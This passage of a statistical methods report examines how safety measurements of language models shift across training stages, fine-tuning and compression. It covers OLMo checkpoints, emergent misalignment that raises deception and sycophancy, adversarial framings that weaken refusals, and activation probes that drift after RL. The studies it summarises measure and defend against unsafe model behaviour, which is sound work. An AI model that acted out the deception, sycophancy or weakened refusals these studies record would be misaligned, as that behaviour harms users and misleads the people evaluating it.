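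Latif and colleagues find higher unsafe rates for Think than for Instruct at every matching stage, but warn that they can't attribute the gap to reasoning because the training data and objectives also differ. At the SFT stage, the gap is also a before-and-after difference, because Instruct-SFT is Think-SFT with more training. They also let reasoning models write up to 12,000 tokens and Instruct models only 1,024, so Think responses had more room for harmful detail.

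The Base figures are the hardest to interpret. Base received its prompts in a different template, and it has had little training in answering requests. Under a rubric based on whether a response gives substantive harmful help, off-topic rambling counts as safe. Some of the difference between Base and a later checkpoint may therefore reflect the model's ability to answer rather than its willingness.

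The best-supported change between adjacent stages is the rise in the unsafe rate at DPO, which occurs in both versions, on both benchmarks and under both SORRY-Bench judges. On AILuminate, the rise is 4.1 standard errors for Instruct and 2.9 for Think if we treat the two checkpoints as independent samples. Pairing would probably make both figures larger. On SORRY-Bench, which has about a third as many prompts, the rises are only 1.7 and 1.5 unpaired standard errors.

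### Opposite changes between stages

On SORRY-Bench, RL reverses much of the rise at DPO for Instruct and all of it for Think. The Instruct rate is 3.0% after SFT, 5.3% after DPO and 3.9% after RL, and the Think rate is 8.9%, 12.2% and 7.6%. Under the benchmark's own judge, the Think rate rises by 11.4 points and then falls by 11.7, so comparing only Think-SFT with Think-RL would show a 0.3-point drop and miss both changes.

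These averages don't show whether RL fixed the failures that DPO introduced. The published Think rates correspond to 39 unsafe responses out of 436 after SFT, 53 after DPO and 33 after RL. So at least 14 prompts turned unsafe at DPO, and at least 20 turned safe at RL. Those 20 could include all 14 new failures, or they could all come from the 39 prompts that were already unsafe after SFT, in which case RL fixed none of the failures that DPO introduced.

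The Instruct model's apparent recovery does not show up on AILuminate, where its unsafe rate roughly doubles from 4.8% after SFT to 9.8% after RL, a rise of more than four unpaired standard errors. The corresponding rise on SORRY-Bench is only 0.9 points, and Latif and colleagues got a difference of the same size by running Instruct-SFT twice. An evaluator who used only SORRY-Bench might reasonably have concluded that RL returned the model to roughly its earlier level of safety.

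### Opposite changes between benchmarks

In three comparisons from the same study, the unsafe rate falls on SORRY-Bench and rises on AILuminate. The changes below are in percentage points and were calculated from rounded published rates, so the last digit may be slightly off. The "plain mean" weights the two benchmarks equally, and the "pooled" change weights every prompt equally.

| Comparison | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate | Plain mean | Pooled |
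|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base to RL-Zero Math | −3.9 | +3.8 | −0.05 | +1.7 |
| Instruct-DPO to Instruct-RL | −1.4 | +0.9 | −0.25 | +0.3 |
| Think-SFT to Think-RL | −1.3 | +1.5 | +0.1 | +0.8 |

RL-Zero Math, which the developers trained on maths problems, is the clearest case. Its SORRY-Bench rate falls from 39.0% to 35.1% and its AILuminate rate rises from 35.4% to 39.2%, so the mean of the two stays at about 37.2% when they are weighted equally. But AILuminate supplies 73% of the prompts, so pooling all the prompts gives a rise of 1.7 points. Latif and colleagues pool prompts this way for their Qwen3 results. From Instruct-DPO to Instruct-RL, the average rises under one weighting and falls under the other.

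The choice of judge also affects the result. In a supplementary comparison with a different judging protocol, Latif and colleagues report that the unsafe rate falls from Base to RL-Zero Math under two judges, from 50% to 46% with Claude Haiku and from 28% to 20% with Claude Opus, but rises from 33% to 41% with a GPT model. The Opus judge sometimes declined to score responses on sensitive topics such as chemical weapons. Its rates exclude those responses, so the judges did not all score the same set. Still, anyone claiming that maths training made Base safer or less safe has to justify the choice of both judge and benchmark.

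The five RL-Zero models show how little "the effect of RL" can mean. All five start from Base, but the developers trained them on different tasks. These are their unsafe rates on AILuminate:

| RL-Zero model | Unsafe rate | Change from Base |
|---|---|---|
| General | 59.3% | +23.9 |
| Math | 39.2% | +3.8 |
| Code | 32.8% | −2.6 |
| Mix | 25.8% | −9.6 |
| Instruction following | 13.9% | −21.5 |

One model rose by more than 20 points and another fell by more than 20, so the average change of −1.2 points doesn't mean that RL has little effect on safety. The shared starting point removes one difference between the models, but each row is a single training run, and the tasks differ in prompts and rewards. The General model's rate may also be high partly because it learned to answer requests of all kinds. As scored by SORRY-Bench's own judge, it fulfilled 89.0% of the harmful requests, compared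 with 55.4% for Base.

### The missing tests of adjacent stages

Nobody has published a paired test of these opposite changes. The only paired OLMo intervals from Latif and colleagues compare the two finished models, Think-RL and Instruct-RL. Think-RL's unsafe rate is higher by 3.67 points on SORRY-Bench (95% interval 1.15 to 6.19) and by 5.58 points on AILuminate (3.67 to 7.50). This is good evidence that the finished models differ, but it cannot show whether RL moved the Instruct model in opposite directions on the two benchmarks.

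The published rates are enough to calculate what such a test would require. Under the two-subgroup rule, each change has to be more than 1.64 standard errors from zero. From Instruct-DPO to Instruct-RL, the number of unsafe responses falls from 23 to 17 on SORRY-Bench and rises from 107 to 117 on AILuminate. The SORRY-Bench change passes only if at most 12 prompts changed label, so at least 14 of the 17 prompts with unsafe responses after RL must also have had them after DPO. The AILuminate change passes only if at least 94 of the 107 prompts with unsafe responses after DPO also had them after RL.

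That is a lot of overlap to expect. For the two finished models, the published SORRY-Bench p-value of 0.0090 is consistent with 25 prompts being unsafe only for Think-RL and 9 only for Instruct-RL. With that split, only 8 of Instruct-RL's 17 unsafe prompts would be unsafe for both models. Consecutive checkpoints should agree more than these two models do, but perhaps not enough to reach that overlap. The opposite signs between Instruct-DPO and Instruct-RL could easily be noise.

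Base to RL-Zero Math is a more promising candidate. On AILuminate, the rise is already 1.9 standard errors without pairing. The fall on SORRY-Bench is 1.2 standard errors without pairing, and pairing would bring it above 1.64 if the correlation between the two checkpoints' labels were above about 0.48. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 for frontier models, so the paired result could be above or below 1.64.

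The item-level labels would settle this question. Latif and colleagues paired their records by prompt ID and say that a public repository holds the labels for each response from "the tuning and evaluation runs", but they do not list the OLMo files by name. If the repository includes those files, anyone can count the flips between every pair of the twelve checkpoints and run the missing tests in minutes. If it doesn't, the checkpoints are public, and scoring two of them again would take only 3,272 responses. The new labels would differ somewhat from the old ones, since repeated runs of the same checkpoint do not match exactly.

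Twelve checkpoints make 66 possible pairs, and the three comparisons in the table above stand out because their published averages moved in opposite directions. A significant result for any of them would need a correction for the search across all 66 pairs, or confirmation on new prompts.

### A cluster of prompts found by search

A benchmark can only reveal changes on the kinds of request its designers thought to include. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) instead searched real user prompts for changes between SFT and DPO. For each prompt, they took one response from each checkpoint, fed both through the SFT model, and took the difference between their average internal activations to get a direction representing how the response changed. They calculated a similar direction for each pair of preferred and rejected responses in the DPO training data. They then grouped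 prompts whose changes resembled the same training pairs, and read each group to see what its prompts had in common.

One group of prompts for OLMo 3 7B consisted of harmful role-play requests, which Xiao and Aranguri gave to both checkpoints again, 50 times each. Harmful responses rose from 39.3% after SFT to 70.0% after DPO, an increase of 30.7 points. Latif and colleagues also found a rise at DPO on both benchmarks in their study, but it was only 2 to 4 points.

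That rise may overstate the overall change, because the search looked for prompts on which the response had changed. Suppose that DPO raises the chance of a harmful response from 30% to 70% on half of a set of prompts and lowers it from 70% to 30% on the other half, so the average stays at 50%. A search that samples one response from each model and keeps only the prompts on which the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied would keep 49% of the first half and 9% of the second. New responses to those prompts would be harmful 36% of the time after SFT and 64% after DPO. A search can therefore produce a result much like the published one even when the overall rate hasn't changed.

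The repeated sampling rules out the possibility that DPO had not changed the chance of a harmful response on any of these prompts and that the original responses were due to luck. If that were so, 50 fresh responses would have shown no systematic rise. The repeated sampling also shows that Xiao and Aranguri exaggerate when they describe the model as susceptible to these requests "only after DPO training", since the SFT checkpoint gave harmful responses to them almost 40% of the time.

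The result therefore shows that DPO made OLMo 3 less safe on some role-play requests. It does not show the average change across role-play requests, or whether gains elsewhere offset the loss. Xiao and Aranguri also do not state how many prompts the group contained, and sampling 50 responses per prompt cannot make up for having few prompts. Testing new role-play requests, chosen without looking at either checkpoint's responses, would give a better estimate.

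Their main study, on the older OLMo 2 7B, comes closer to that. Their search suggested that DPO had made the model more likely to comply when a harmful request came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Xiao and Aranguri then sampled 100 responses to each of 120 user prompts with this structure, drawn at random from a large collection of conversations. The SFT model almost never gave a harmful response, with or without the formatting instruction. The DPO model did so 7.6% of the time with the instruction, and much less often without it. A benchmark of requests without formatting instructions would have missed most of this increase.

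The published 95% interval of ±0.36 points around the 7.6% is probably too narrow, since even 12,000 independent responses would give about ±0.48, but the rise from near zero is large enough that this doesn't matter. Xiao and Aranguri could not tell from the released checkpoints whether particular training pairs caused the rise, so they retrained the model with those pairs altered.

### Recall and an internal probe

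One measure can fall across a set of checkpoints while another appears flat on the same checkpoints. In an example from outside safety, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026, *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*) tested whether models remember pairings given in the prompt. In each trial, the model reads which tasks are assigned to several entities, followed by some distracting text, and must then say which task belongs to one of the entities. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct task from the model's internal activations.

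Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an OLMo 3 model through 2,400 steps of RL on coding problems. With ten pairings to remember, recall fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while they detected no trend in the probe's accuracy. They warn against concluding that the model kept the information but stopped using it, because a non-significant trend does not prove that the information stayed constant.

The trend test probably had very little power. The paper's usual test is a rank correlation, and the released branch had five usable checkpoints. With five points, the exact test reaches p < 0.05 only if accuracy moves in the same direction at every step, so a steady decline with one small reversal would count as no trend. In another analysis of RL on a coding reward, the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint did decline, from 0.864 to 0.792 (p = 0.012). The reported p-values imply that this analysis used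 seven checkpoints.

The evidence for the fall in recall is not strong either. With 300 trials per checkpoint, an unpaired 95% interval for the 8-point fall runs from about −16 points to just below zero. If every checkpoint was tested on the same trials, a paired interval computed from the trial-level results would probably be narrower.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also show that a probe can mislead if it is not refitted as the model changes. A probe they fitted once, on the base model, fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over the same coding run in which the refitted probe fell only to 0.792, so refitting removed about half of the apparent loss. A safety monitor that reads a model's activations could have the same problem. If a developer trains the monitor on the SFT checkpoint and reuses it after RL, its readings may change because it fits the new activations less well, even if the model's behavior has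 not changed.

In the same study, OLMo 2 7B failed 194 of 400 recall trials at Base, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RL. The total fell by only one between DPO and RL, but the published counts are consistent with any odd number of trials from 1 to 97 switching between pass and fail.

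## What controlled experiments on one starting model show

A controlled experiment can show which part of a training stage changed a model's safety, which is rarely possible with released checkpoints. Researchers make a known change to one model and score it on the same items before and after. If they then make another version with only one part of that change altered, comparing the two changed versions shows the effect of that part.

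The same paired statistics apply to controlled experiments as to released checkpoints. The main weakness is that most of these experiments use one training run per change, and an effect found in one run may not appear in another.

Some of the experiments below train a model further, while others compress it or reduce the computation it does for each token. Compression and reduced computation are not training stages, and the size of their effects can't be used to predict the effects of DPO or RL. They are still good evidence of how an average can hide changes on individual test items, because engineers usually choose settings that barely change the average score.

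### Three attempts to make one model safer

Latif and colleagues tried to make VibeThinker-3B safer in three ways, each time starting from the released weights. At every step, evolution strategies (ES) makes 30 variants of the model by randomly perturbing its weights, scores their responses, and moves the model toward the variants that scored well. ESPG, the method they propose, adds to ES a pull back toward the original weights. GRPO is a widely used form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. All three runs used the same reward, which favored refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. The researchers trained the model with a system prompt instructing it to behave safely, then removed the prompt for the final test.

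The test used 200 harmful prompts, 100 each from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench, with eight responses per prompt. The judge read each whole response, including the visible reasoning. The changes below are in percentage points relative to the original model, with 95% intervals from 5,000 paired resamples of the prompts.

| Version | Unsafe rate | Change, all prompts | Change, AILuminate | Change, SORRY-Bench |
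|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.4% | | | |
| ES | 13.8% | −1.7 (−3.9 to +0.4) | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.5) | −2.8 (−6.5 to +1.1) |
| ESPG | 9.9% | −5.5 (−7.6 to −3.5) | −3.6 (−5.8 to −1.6) | −7.4 (−11.0 to −3.9) |
| GRPO | 15.2% | −0.2 (−1.9 to +1.6) | −1.3 (−3.5 to +0.8) | +0.9 (−1.9 to +3.9) |

The overall rate barely changed under GRPO. The estimated change is negative on AILuminate and positive on SORRY-Bench, but both intervals include zero. The two estimates differ by 2.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.4 to +5.8, calculated from the published intervals. The data therefore fit no change just as well as they fit opposite changes that cancelled out. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2.2 points, we would need about 550 prompts from each benchmark, again with eight responses per prompt, and SORRY-Bench has only 440 base prompts.

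The same numbers illustrate how an average can pass an equivalence test that its parts fail. With a margin of 3 points, GRPO's overall change would pass, since its 90% interval runs from about −1.7 to +1.3. Neither benchmark would pass by itself, because the intervals reach about −3.1 on AILuminate and +3.3 on SORRY-Bench. (The study set no margin in advance, so this is only an illustration.)

The rate of unsafe responses did change on individual prompts. The width of the overall interval implies that the paired differences had a standard deviation of about 13 points, or roughly one response in eight. Sampling alone could explain this, because the number of unsafe responses varies between runs even when the model is unchanged. Latif and colleagues have released the 6,400 labels behind the table, so anyone can check whether the rates changed more than expected from sampling.

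GRPO probably did change the model in other ways. The tuned version solved ten fewer maths problems than the original. It also reached the highest average reward of the three during training, although it trained on different prompts. The safety system prompt was in place when the model earned that reward, so GRPO may have taught it to behave well only with that system prompt. This experiment can't confirm that, because the final test also used different requests and sampling settings.

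ESPG's result is much clearer. Its unsafe rate fell on both benchmarks, and both intervals exclude zero, so the direction of the change doesn't depend on how an evaluator weights the benchmarks. ES and ESPG used the same 30 training prompts, reward and random seed, and differed only in the pull toward the original weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of that pull. ESPG's unsafe rate was 3.8 points lower than ES's (95% interval 1.6 to 6.1). The researchers estimated this difference directly instead of checking whether each run's change was significant and comparing the answers. The gap between ESPG and GRPO is harder to interpret because GRPO trained on 1,000 prompts and generated a different number of responses.

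The size of the ESPG gain is uncertain for several reasons. Each method had only one training seed, and the researchers had tested earlier runs on the same 200 prompts while developing the method. Most importantly, Claude Opus 4.8 supplied both the training reward and the final labels. The ESPG run received about 3,000 grades for each training prompt, so the model had ample opportunity to learn that judge's preferences. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, which played no part in the training, the share of requests fulfilled also fell substantially, from 38.5% to 19.0%. But these two figures may come from different sampling settings, so they are weak confirmation. The study also did not test separately for over-refusal, so some of the gain could come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

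### Fine-tuning on maths problems

Many developers fine-tune a model to improve it at one task without intending to change its safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested how such fine-tuning affects safety. They trained four small instruction-tuned models from the Llama and Qwen families on each of five harmless datasets. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For each model and dataset, they tried four LoRA settings and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, for a total of 400 checkpoints.

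They then gave the checkpoints 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources, with Llama Guard 3 as the main judge:

- 700 from BeaverTails-Eval
- 500 from BeaverTails-Intent, a set they built by asking GPT-4o to classify the intent behind requests and keeping a random selection of the harmful ones
- 440 from SORRY-Bench
- 200 from the unsafe half of XSTest

The benchmark results conflicted most clearly for Llama-3.1-8B after training on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. At the end of training, the model's unsafe rate was well below its initial level on SORRY-Bench but above it on BeaverTails-Intent. Whether maths training appeared to make the model safer therefore depended on which benchmark an evaluator used.

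In the pooled set, these changes offset each other. Given the number of prompts from each source, a 5-point fall on SORRY-Bench would cancel a 4.4-point rise on BeaverTails-Intent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues describe the final unsafe rates of both 8B models as comparable to the initial rates across the datasets and settings. For Llama-8B on GSM8K, the checkpoint with the best maths score had an accuracy of 68.5%, up from 45.9%, and a pooled unsafe rate of 6.9%, up from 5.1%. The rise in the unsafe rate is about 2.3 standard errors, calculated without pairing results by prompt.

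The unsafe rate generally rose during the first two passes through the data and then fell. A developer who compared only the initial and final models could miss both the rise and the fall. An evaluator who skips the DPO checkpoint between SFT and RL in OLMo 3 could miss changes in the same way.

The evidence that rates changed in opposite directions on the two benchmarks is inconclusive. The rates for each benchmark appear only in a plot of averages over the four LoRA settings, with no paired test or interval for the change. If the initial rate on SORRY-Bench was near the pooled 5%, the unpaired standard error for one checkpoint's change on 440 prompts would be about 1.5 percentage points. The benchmarks may also differ in quality. The researchers describe the BeaverTails-Intent selection as unambiguously harmful, but when they checked 100 prompts, their classifications matched GPT-4o's on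 only 78% of them.

The same study shows how a judge's errors can look like a change in safety. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and a model trained on it learns to answer with a single letter. After this training, Qwen3-4B's measured unsafe rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%, and Qwen3-8B's from 6.8% to 35.8%. The researchers read the responses and found that many were incoherent and some were just a letter. Llama Guard had labeled many of these as unsafe, even though a single letter gives no harmful help. False alarms like these could hide a real improvement in a pooled average. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely another language model finds the text, next to every safety score.

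They also found that refusals and unsafe responses could both fall during training. Between the first and fifth passes of training Llama-3.2-1B on general instructions, the share of responses that Llama Guard rated unsafe fell, while the model complied with more requests according to SORRY-Bench's own judge. Both results could be correct because a response can be safe without being a refusal.

### Eight behaviors and the room left to worsen

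Researchers found that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code also led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result known as emergent misalignment. Most later studies measured the effect as a single rate over a small set of questions, often only eight. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviors separately: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy.

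The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, with one run for each combination. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good responses in place of the bad ones. The controls hardly changed on the EMERGE benchmark. Since they went through the same fine-tuning, this is strong evidence that the bad responses caused the shifts in the other models. EMERGE has 3,202 items, and the researchers excluded any that resembled the training topic, so a model trained on insecure code was not tested on requests for malware.

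For each behavior, let *r* be the share of responses that show it before fine-tuning and *r*′ the share afterwards. EMERGE reports

scaled change = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*).

The denominator is the largest possible increase in the behavior. A score of 0 means no net change, and 1 means that every response now shows the behavior. The formula also equals 1 − (1 − *r*′)/(1 − *r*), which is the net fraction of good responses that fine-tuning removed.

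Scaling helps when behaviors start from very different levels. The models' deception rates before fine-tuning were between 46% and 70%. A rate of 70% cannot rise by more than 30 points, so raw changes could make deception look more stable than behaviors that start near zero.

But the scaling also changes how much each raw point counts:

| Before | After | Raw change, points | Scaled change |
|---|---|---|---|
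| 5% | 15% | +10 | +0.11 |
| 70% | 80% | +10 | +0.33 |
| 5% | 0% | −5 | −0.05 |
| 70% | 60% | −10 | −0.33 |
| 70% | 0% | −70 | −2.33 |

A 10-point rise counts about three times as much when the behavior starts at 70% as when it starts at 5%. Scaled rises cannot exceed +1, but scaled falls from a high starting rate can go far below −1. EMERGE's aggregate is the plain average of the scaled changes, so a 10-point fall in a behavior that starts at 70% would cancel a rise of almost 32 points in one that starts at 5%. Sampling error grows by the same factor, so behaviors with high starting rates also add more noise to the aggregate.

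Scaling can also make a serious change at a low rate look trivial. If the rate of helping with weapons of mass destruction rose from 1% to 4%, it would quadruple, but the scaled change would be only 0.03. Readers therefore also need the raw rates, which Domingues and colleagues provide.

In the published results, averaged over the 13 datasets, only one of the 64 scaled changes, one for each model and behavior, is negative (−0.001), so opposite signs were not the main problem. The aggregate can still hide a large change in one behavior by averaging it with small changes in the others. Gemma-4-31B has an aggregate of 0.079, the second lowest of the eight models, but its scaled change for deception is 0.425, and none of its other seven behaviors exceeds 0.066. The rise in deception would be about 13 to 23 percentage points, depending on where its initial rate lies between 46% and 70%.

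The older eight-question rate leaves out even more information about individual behaviors. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with matching rates on those questions. For the behavior that differed most in the median pair, the scaled change differed by 0.28, compared with 0.07 from resampling the items for a single model. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged a rate of 0.00 on the eight questions, even though discrimination had risen by an average of 0.18. The eight-question rate does track the overall amount of change quite well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 with the aggregate. But it measures behavior only after fine-tuning, because the researchers did not give the eight questions to the original models.

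One model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed. Its aggregate was 0.001, and no behavior moved by more than 0.005, so the small aggregate cannot be the result of large changes in opposite directions canceling out. The training may have been too weak, since the LoRA setup modified attention in only 16 of the model's 64 layers and did not modify the different sequence-processing component in the other 48. The result is evidence that this fine-tuning had little effect on the model, but not that the model would resist a method that modified more of its weights.

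EMERGE scores only coherent responses. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B reduced its share of coherent responses by 26.5 percentage points, so the comparison with the original model uses a smaller and possibly unusual subset of the tuned model's responses.

### Answer flips under compression

Compression reduces the memory or computation needed to run a model. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits, and pruning removes some weights or whole layers. Engineers usually check that accuracy has stayed about the same and conclude that little else has changed.

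Dutta and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) and gave answer flips their name. They found that accuracy could change by 2% or less while 5% or more of the answers changed. For example, if 5% of answers flip and accuracy falls by 2 points, 3.5% have gone from right to wrong and 1.5% from wrong to right.

*Beyond Perplexity* (2024) reports that increasingly severe compression affected protected groups unequally. It recommends testing each group and dialect separately because an overall score can hide shifts between them.

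In a later, larger study, *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen tested 50 quantized models on 13 bias benchmarks. They found that up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. Bias worsened by up to 18.6% for some groups and improved by up to 14.1% for others. These are the largest changes among many comparisons, so chance probably contributed to them.

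The study also suggests why many responses can flip without changing the average. Responses the original model was uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to flip as confident ones. If a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, a small change to its weights can switch its answer in either direction. A change unrelated to bias can thus cause many flips in both directions, which will roughly cancel out. A high flip rate is therefore weak evidence of systematic harm. Flips in one direction within a group that the evaluator chose in advance would be stronger evidence.

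### Opposite shifts in bias scores

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns across 11 compression methods and three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. One of their tests, WinoBias, examines gender stereotypes about occupations. Its bias score is the share of items on which the model prefers the stereotypical answer.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found two clear examples of opposite estimates under a nearly flat total. Changes are in percentage points and approximate:

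| Compression | Male examples | Female examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniQuant, 3-bit quantization | +6 | −4 | near 0 |
| ShortGPT, 15% pruning | +7 | −9 | small |

The results by gender suggest that compression strengthened the model's stereotypes for men and weakened them for women, though an overall score would suggest no change. Wu and colleagues report similar patterns under several other settings, so the result is less likely to be due to chance. But all the settings share the same items and original responses, so they do not provide independent confirmation.

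They plot intervals for each gender but don't test the difference between them. Results for another pruning method, SparseGPT, allow a rough calculation. Its overall change was −2.2 points, with a 95% interval from −9.1 to +4.2. If the two results in the table were equally noisy and each gender made up half the items, the standard error would be about 4.8 points for each gender and 6.8 for the difference. The 16-point gap under ShortGPT would then be 2.4 standard errors from zero, and the 10-point gap under OmniQuant only 1.5. The ShortGPT result would therefore be good evidence that compression affected the two groups differently. Under the stricter two-subgroup rule, however, neither method's results would establish that the changes had opposite signs.

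The SparseGPT interval is also too wide to support equivalence within 3 points, so the data leave open whether the overall score changed.

Wu and colleagues also looked for the subgroup with the largest change in each setting. Under SparseGPT, Llama's stereotypical preference for "secretary" fell by 53.1 points, with an interval from −77.7 to −14.1. An interval that wide suggests the subgroup had fewer than about 40 items. Under 10% ShortGPT pruning, Qwen3-8B's score for Down's syndrome on another bias benchmark, BBQ, rose by 37.5 points, but the interval runs from −17.3 to +74.4. The overall BBQ score fell by only 1.2 points.

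These examples show that a large subgroup change can almost disappear in an average. They are much weaker evidence about secretaries or Down's syndrome, because the researchers picked the largest of many noisy estimates.

### Running fewer experts

Some language models contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Running even fewer experts makes such a model faster. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doing this weakens refusals. Its audit uses most of the paired methods in this report and is a good template for testing training stages.

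They gave 472 harmful requests to each model, once with its normal number of experts and once with about two thirds as many. Each request appeared in plain form and inside two published adversarial framings that make refusal less likely. The main analysis covered seven models and three framings, for 21 comparisons. They tested each comparison with the exact McNemar test and applied the Holm correction across all 21. They counted a change as equivalent to zero if its 90% interval lay within ±3 points.

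The table gives each model's original unsafe rate in percent, with the change in points in brackets, as labeled by Llama Guard 3.

| Model | Plain requests | First framing | Second framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 7.6 (+0.0) | 46.6 (+18.4) | 79.9 (+6.8) |
| OLMoE | 3.4 (−0.6) | 24.2 (+9.5) | 30.9 (+5.3) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 12.3 (+3.4) | 43.6 (+6.6) | 45.3 (−2.3) |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 8.7 (+0.8) | 41.7 (+0.8) | 58.5 (+6.8) |
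| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.7 (−0.6) | 6.6 (−0.6) | 0.2 (+0.0) |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.3 (+0.0) | 10.0 (−4.2) | 5.5 (−3.6) |
| Moonlight-16B | 37.3 (−4.9) | 86.9 (−5.3) | 91.7 (−0.6) |

Under the first framing, the rises of 18.4, 9.5 and 6.6 points are significant after correction. Qwen3 and Moonlight became safer, and the other two models did not change significantly. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than 2 points, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would have seen little change.

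Averaging over models would hide much of the variation between them. On plain requests, the average change across the seven models is −0.3 points, but individual changes range from −4.9 to +3.4. Under the first framing, the average is +3.6, although Qwen1.5-MoE shows a large rise and Moonlight improves.

The most instructive case is Qwen1.5-MoE, which gave 36 unsafe responses to 472 plain requests before the change and 36 after it. Even if all 36 original failures became safe and 36 other responses became unsafe, the 90% interval for the change in the unsafe rate would stay just inside ±3 points. With fewer flips the interval would be narrower, so the plain result meets the audit's standard for equivalence however many labels changed. On the same requests in the first framing, the unsafe rate rose by 18.4 points. A test with only plain requests could therefore have produced a statistically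 sound claim of no change that was wrong for users who reworded their requests.

Under the first framing, the published figures imply that 101 responses became unsafe and 14 became safe, far more changes than in reruns of the unmodified model. Two people who did not know which version had produced each response also labeled a sample. Counting only clearly harmful responses, they found a rise of 13.6 points (95% interval 9.5 to 19.1), so the judge's estimate was somewhat too high. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the same count rose by only 2.5 points, which was not significant, but including partly harmful responses gave a significant rise of 4.7 points.

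For Qwen1.5-MoE, using fewer experts for only the prompt and the first token of the response reproduced 91% of the rise in its unsafe rate. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the rise, because a 4-bit quantized version lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts, yet its unsafe rate fell by 8.5 points.

They then built a fix, SafeStart, which runs all the experts for the prompt and the first eight response tokens, then fewer after that. Under the first framing, it brought the three affected models' changes to between −0.6 and +1.3 points. The combined change was +0.4, with a 90% interval from −0.6 to +1.6, well inside the margin.

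Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues chose the audit's 21 comparisons and 3-point margin after the first two models had already run, which is a weakness in its planning. They therefore tested the fix on 889 new requests, in case those choices happened to suit the original ones, and set the analysis before the models generated any responses. Running fewer experts, again with the first framing, raised the unsafe rate by 21.4 points on Qwen1.5-MoE, 10.3 on OLMoE and 5.8 on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. With SafeStart, the rises were 0.6, 0.8 and 2.6 points. Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE passed a non-inferiority test with a 3-point margin, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not, because the data could not rule out a rise of 3 points or more.

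## What repeated evaluation and repeated training show

Most of the studies so far evaluated each checkpoint once and trained each version once. A second evaluation of the same checkpoint gives somewhat different labels, and a second training run gives a somewhat different checkpoint. An interval from resampling the items accounts for only part of this variation.

### What resampling the items leaves out

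Let *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ again be an item's true chances of an unsafe response at the earlier and later stages. Suppose a developer repeats the later stage's training *R* times, and each item gets *K* responses per stage, spread evenly over the runs. Then, approximately,

variance of the net change = *I*/*n* + *S*/(*nK*) + *T*/*R*.

The first two terms restate the earlier formula for repeated responses, with *I* for the item variance, Var(*p*ᴮ − *p*ᴬ), and *S* for the response variance, the average of *p*ᴬ(1 − *p*ᴬ) + *p*ᴮ(1 − *p*ᴮ). *T* is the training-run variance, which measures how much the overall change differs between runs with the same data and settings but different random seeds. (The formula leaves out a smaller term, which arises when different runs change different items.)

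A paired bootstrap over items captures the first two terms together, because each item's paired difference includes the random variation in its responses. It does not capture the third term at all, because the same trained checkpoint answers every item.

The interval also does not account for anything else that affects many items at once. For example, if a model provider changes its service between two executions (complete runs of an evaluation), hundreds of labels can shift together.

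Judges add both random variation and consistent differences in strictness. When Latif and colleagues had judges grade the same responses repeatedly, Claude Haiku agreed with itself 96% of the time, a GPT model 95% and Claude Opus 99%. Different judges agreed on only 87% to 94% of responses. Haiku labeled about 23% of the shared responses unsafe, compared with 16% for GPT and 11% for Opus. Averaging several labels from one judge reduces the random variation but not the effect of the judge's strictness. A judge that changes its label on 4% of identical responses would produce about 40 flips between two identical sets of 1,000.

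### Flips when nothing has changed

If an item has the same chance *p* of an unsafe response at both stages, and the two responses are independent, it has a *p*(1 − *p*) chance of flipping from safe to unsafe and the same chance of flipping from unsafe to safe. An item with *p* = 0.5 therefore flips half the time, while one with *p* = 0.01 flips about 2% of the time.

Now imagine that the 1,000 requests in the invented example consist of 42 that always get an unsafe response, 802 that never do, and 156 with *p* = 0.5. If nothing changes between SFT and DPO, the expected counts are almost the same as the invented ones:

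| | Expected with no change | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe at both stages | 81 | 82 |
| Safe to unsafe | 39 | 40 |
| Unsafe to safe | 39 | 38 |
| Safe at both stages | 841 | 840 |

A flip rate of 7.8% is therefore not evidence by itself that DPO changed anything. But noise cannot explain the opposite changes on direct and role-play requests. If nothing had changed, the flips within each subgroup would also split like fair coin tosses, and splits at least as lopsided as 4 to 34 and 36 to 4 would each occur less than once in a million. This argument holds only if the evaluator chose the subgroups before seeing the labels.

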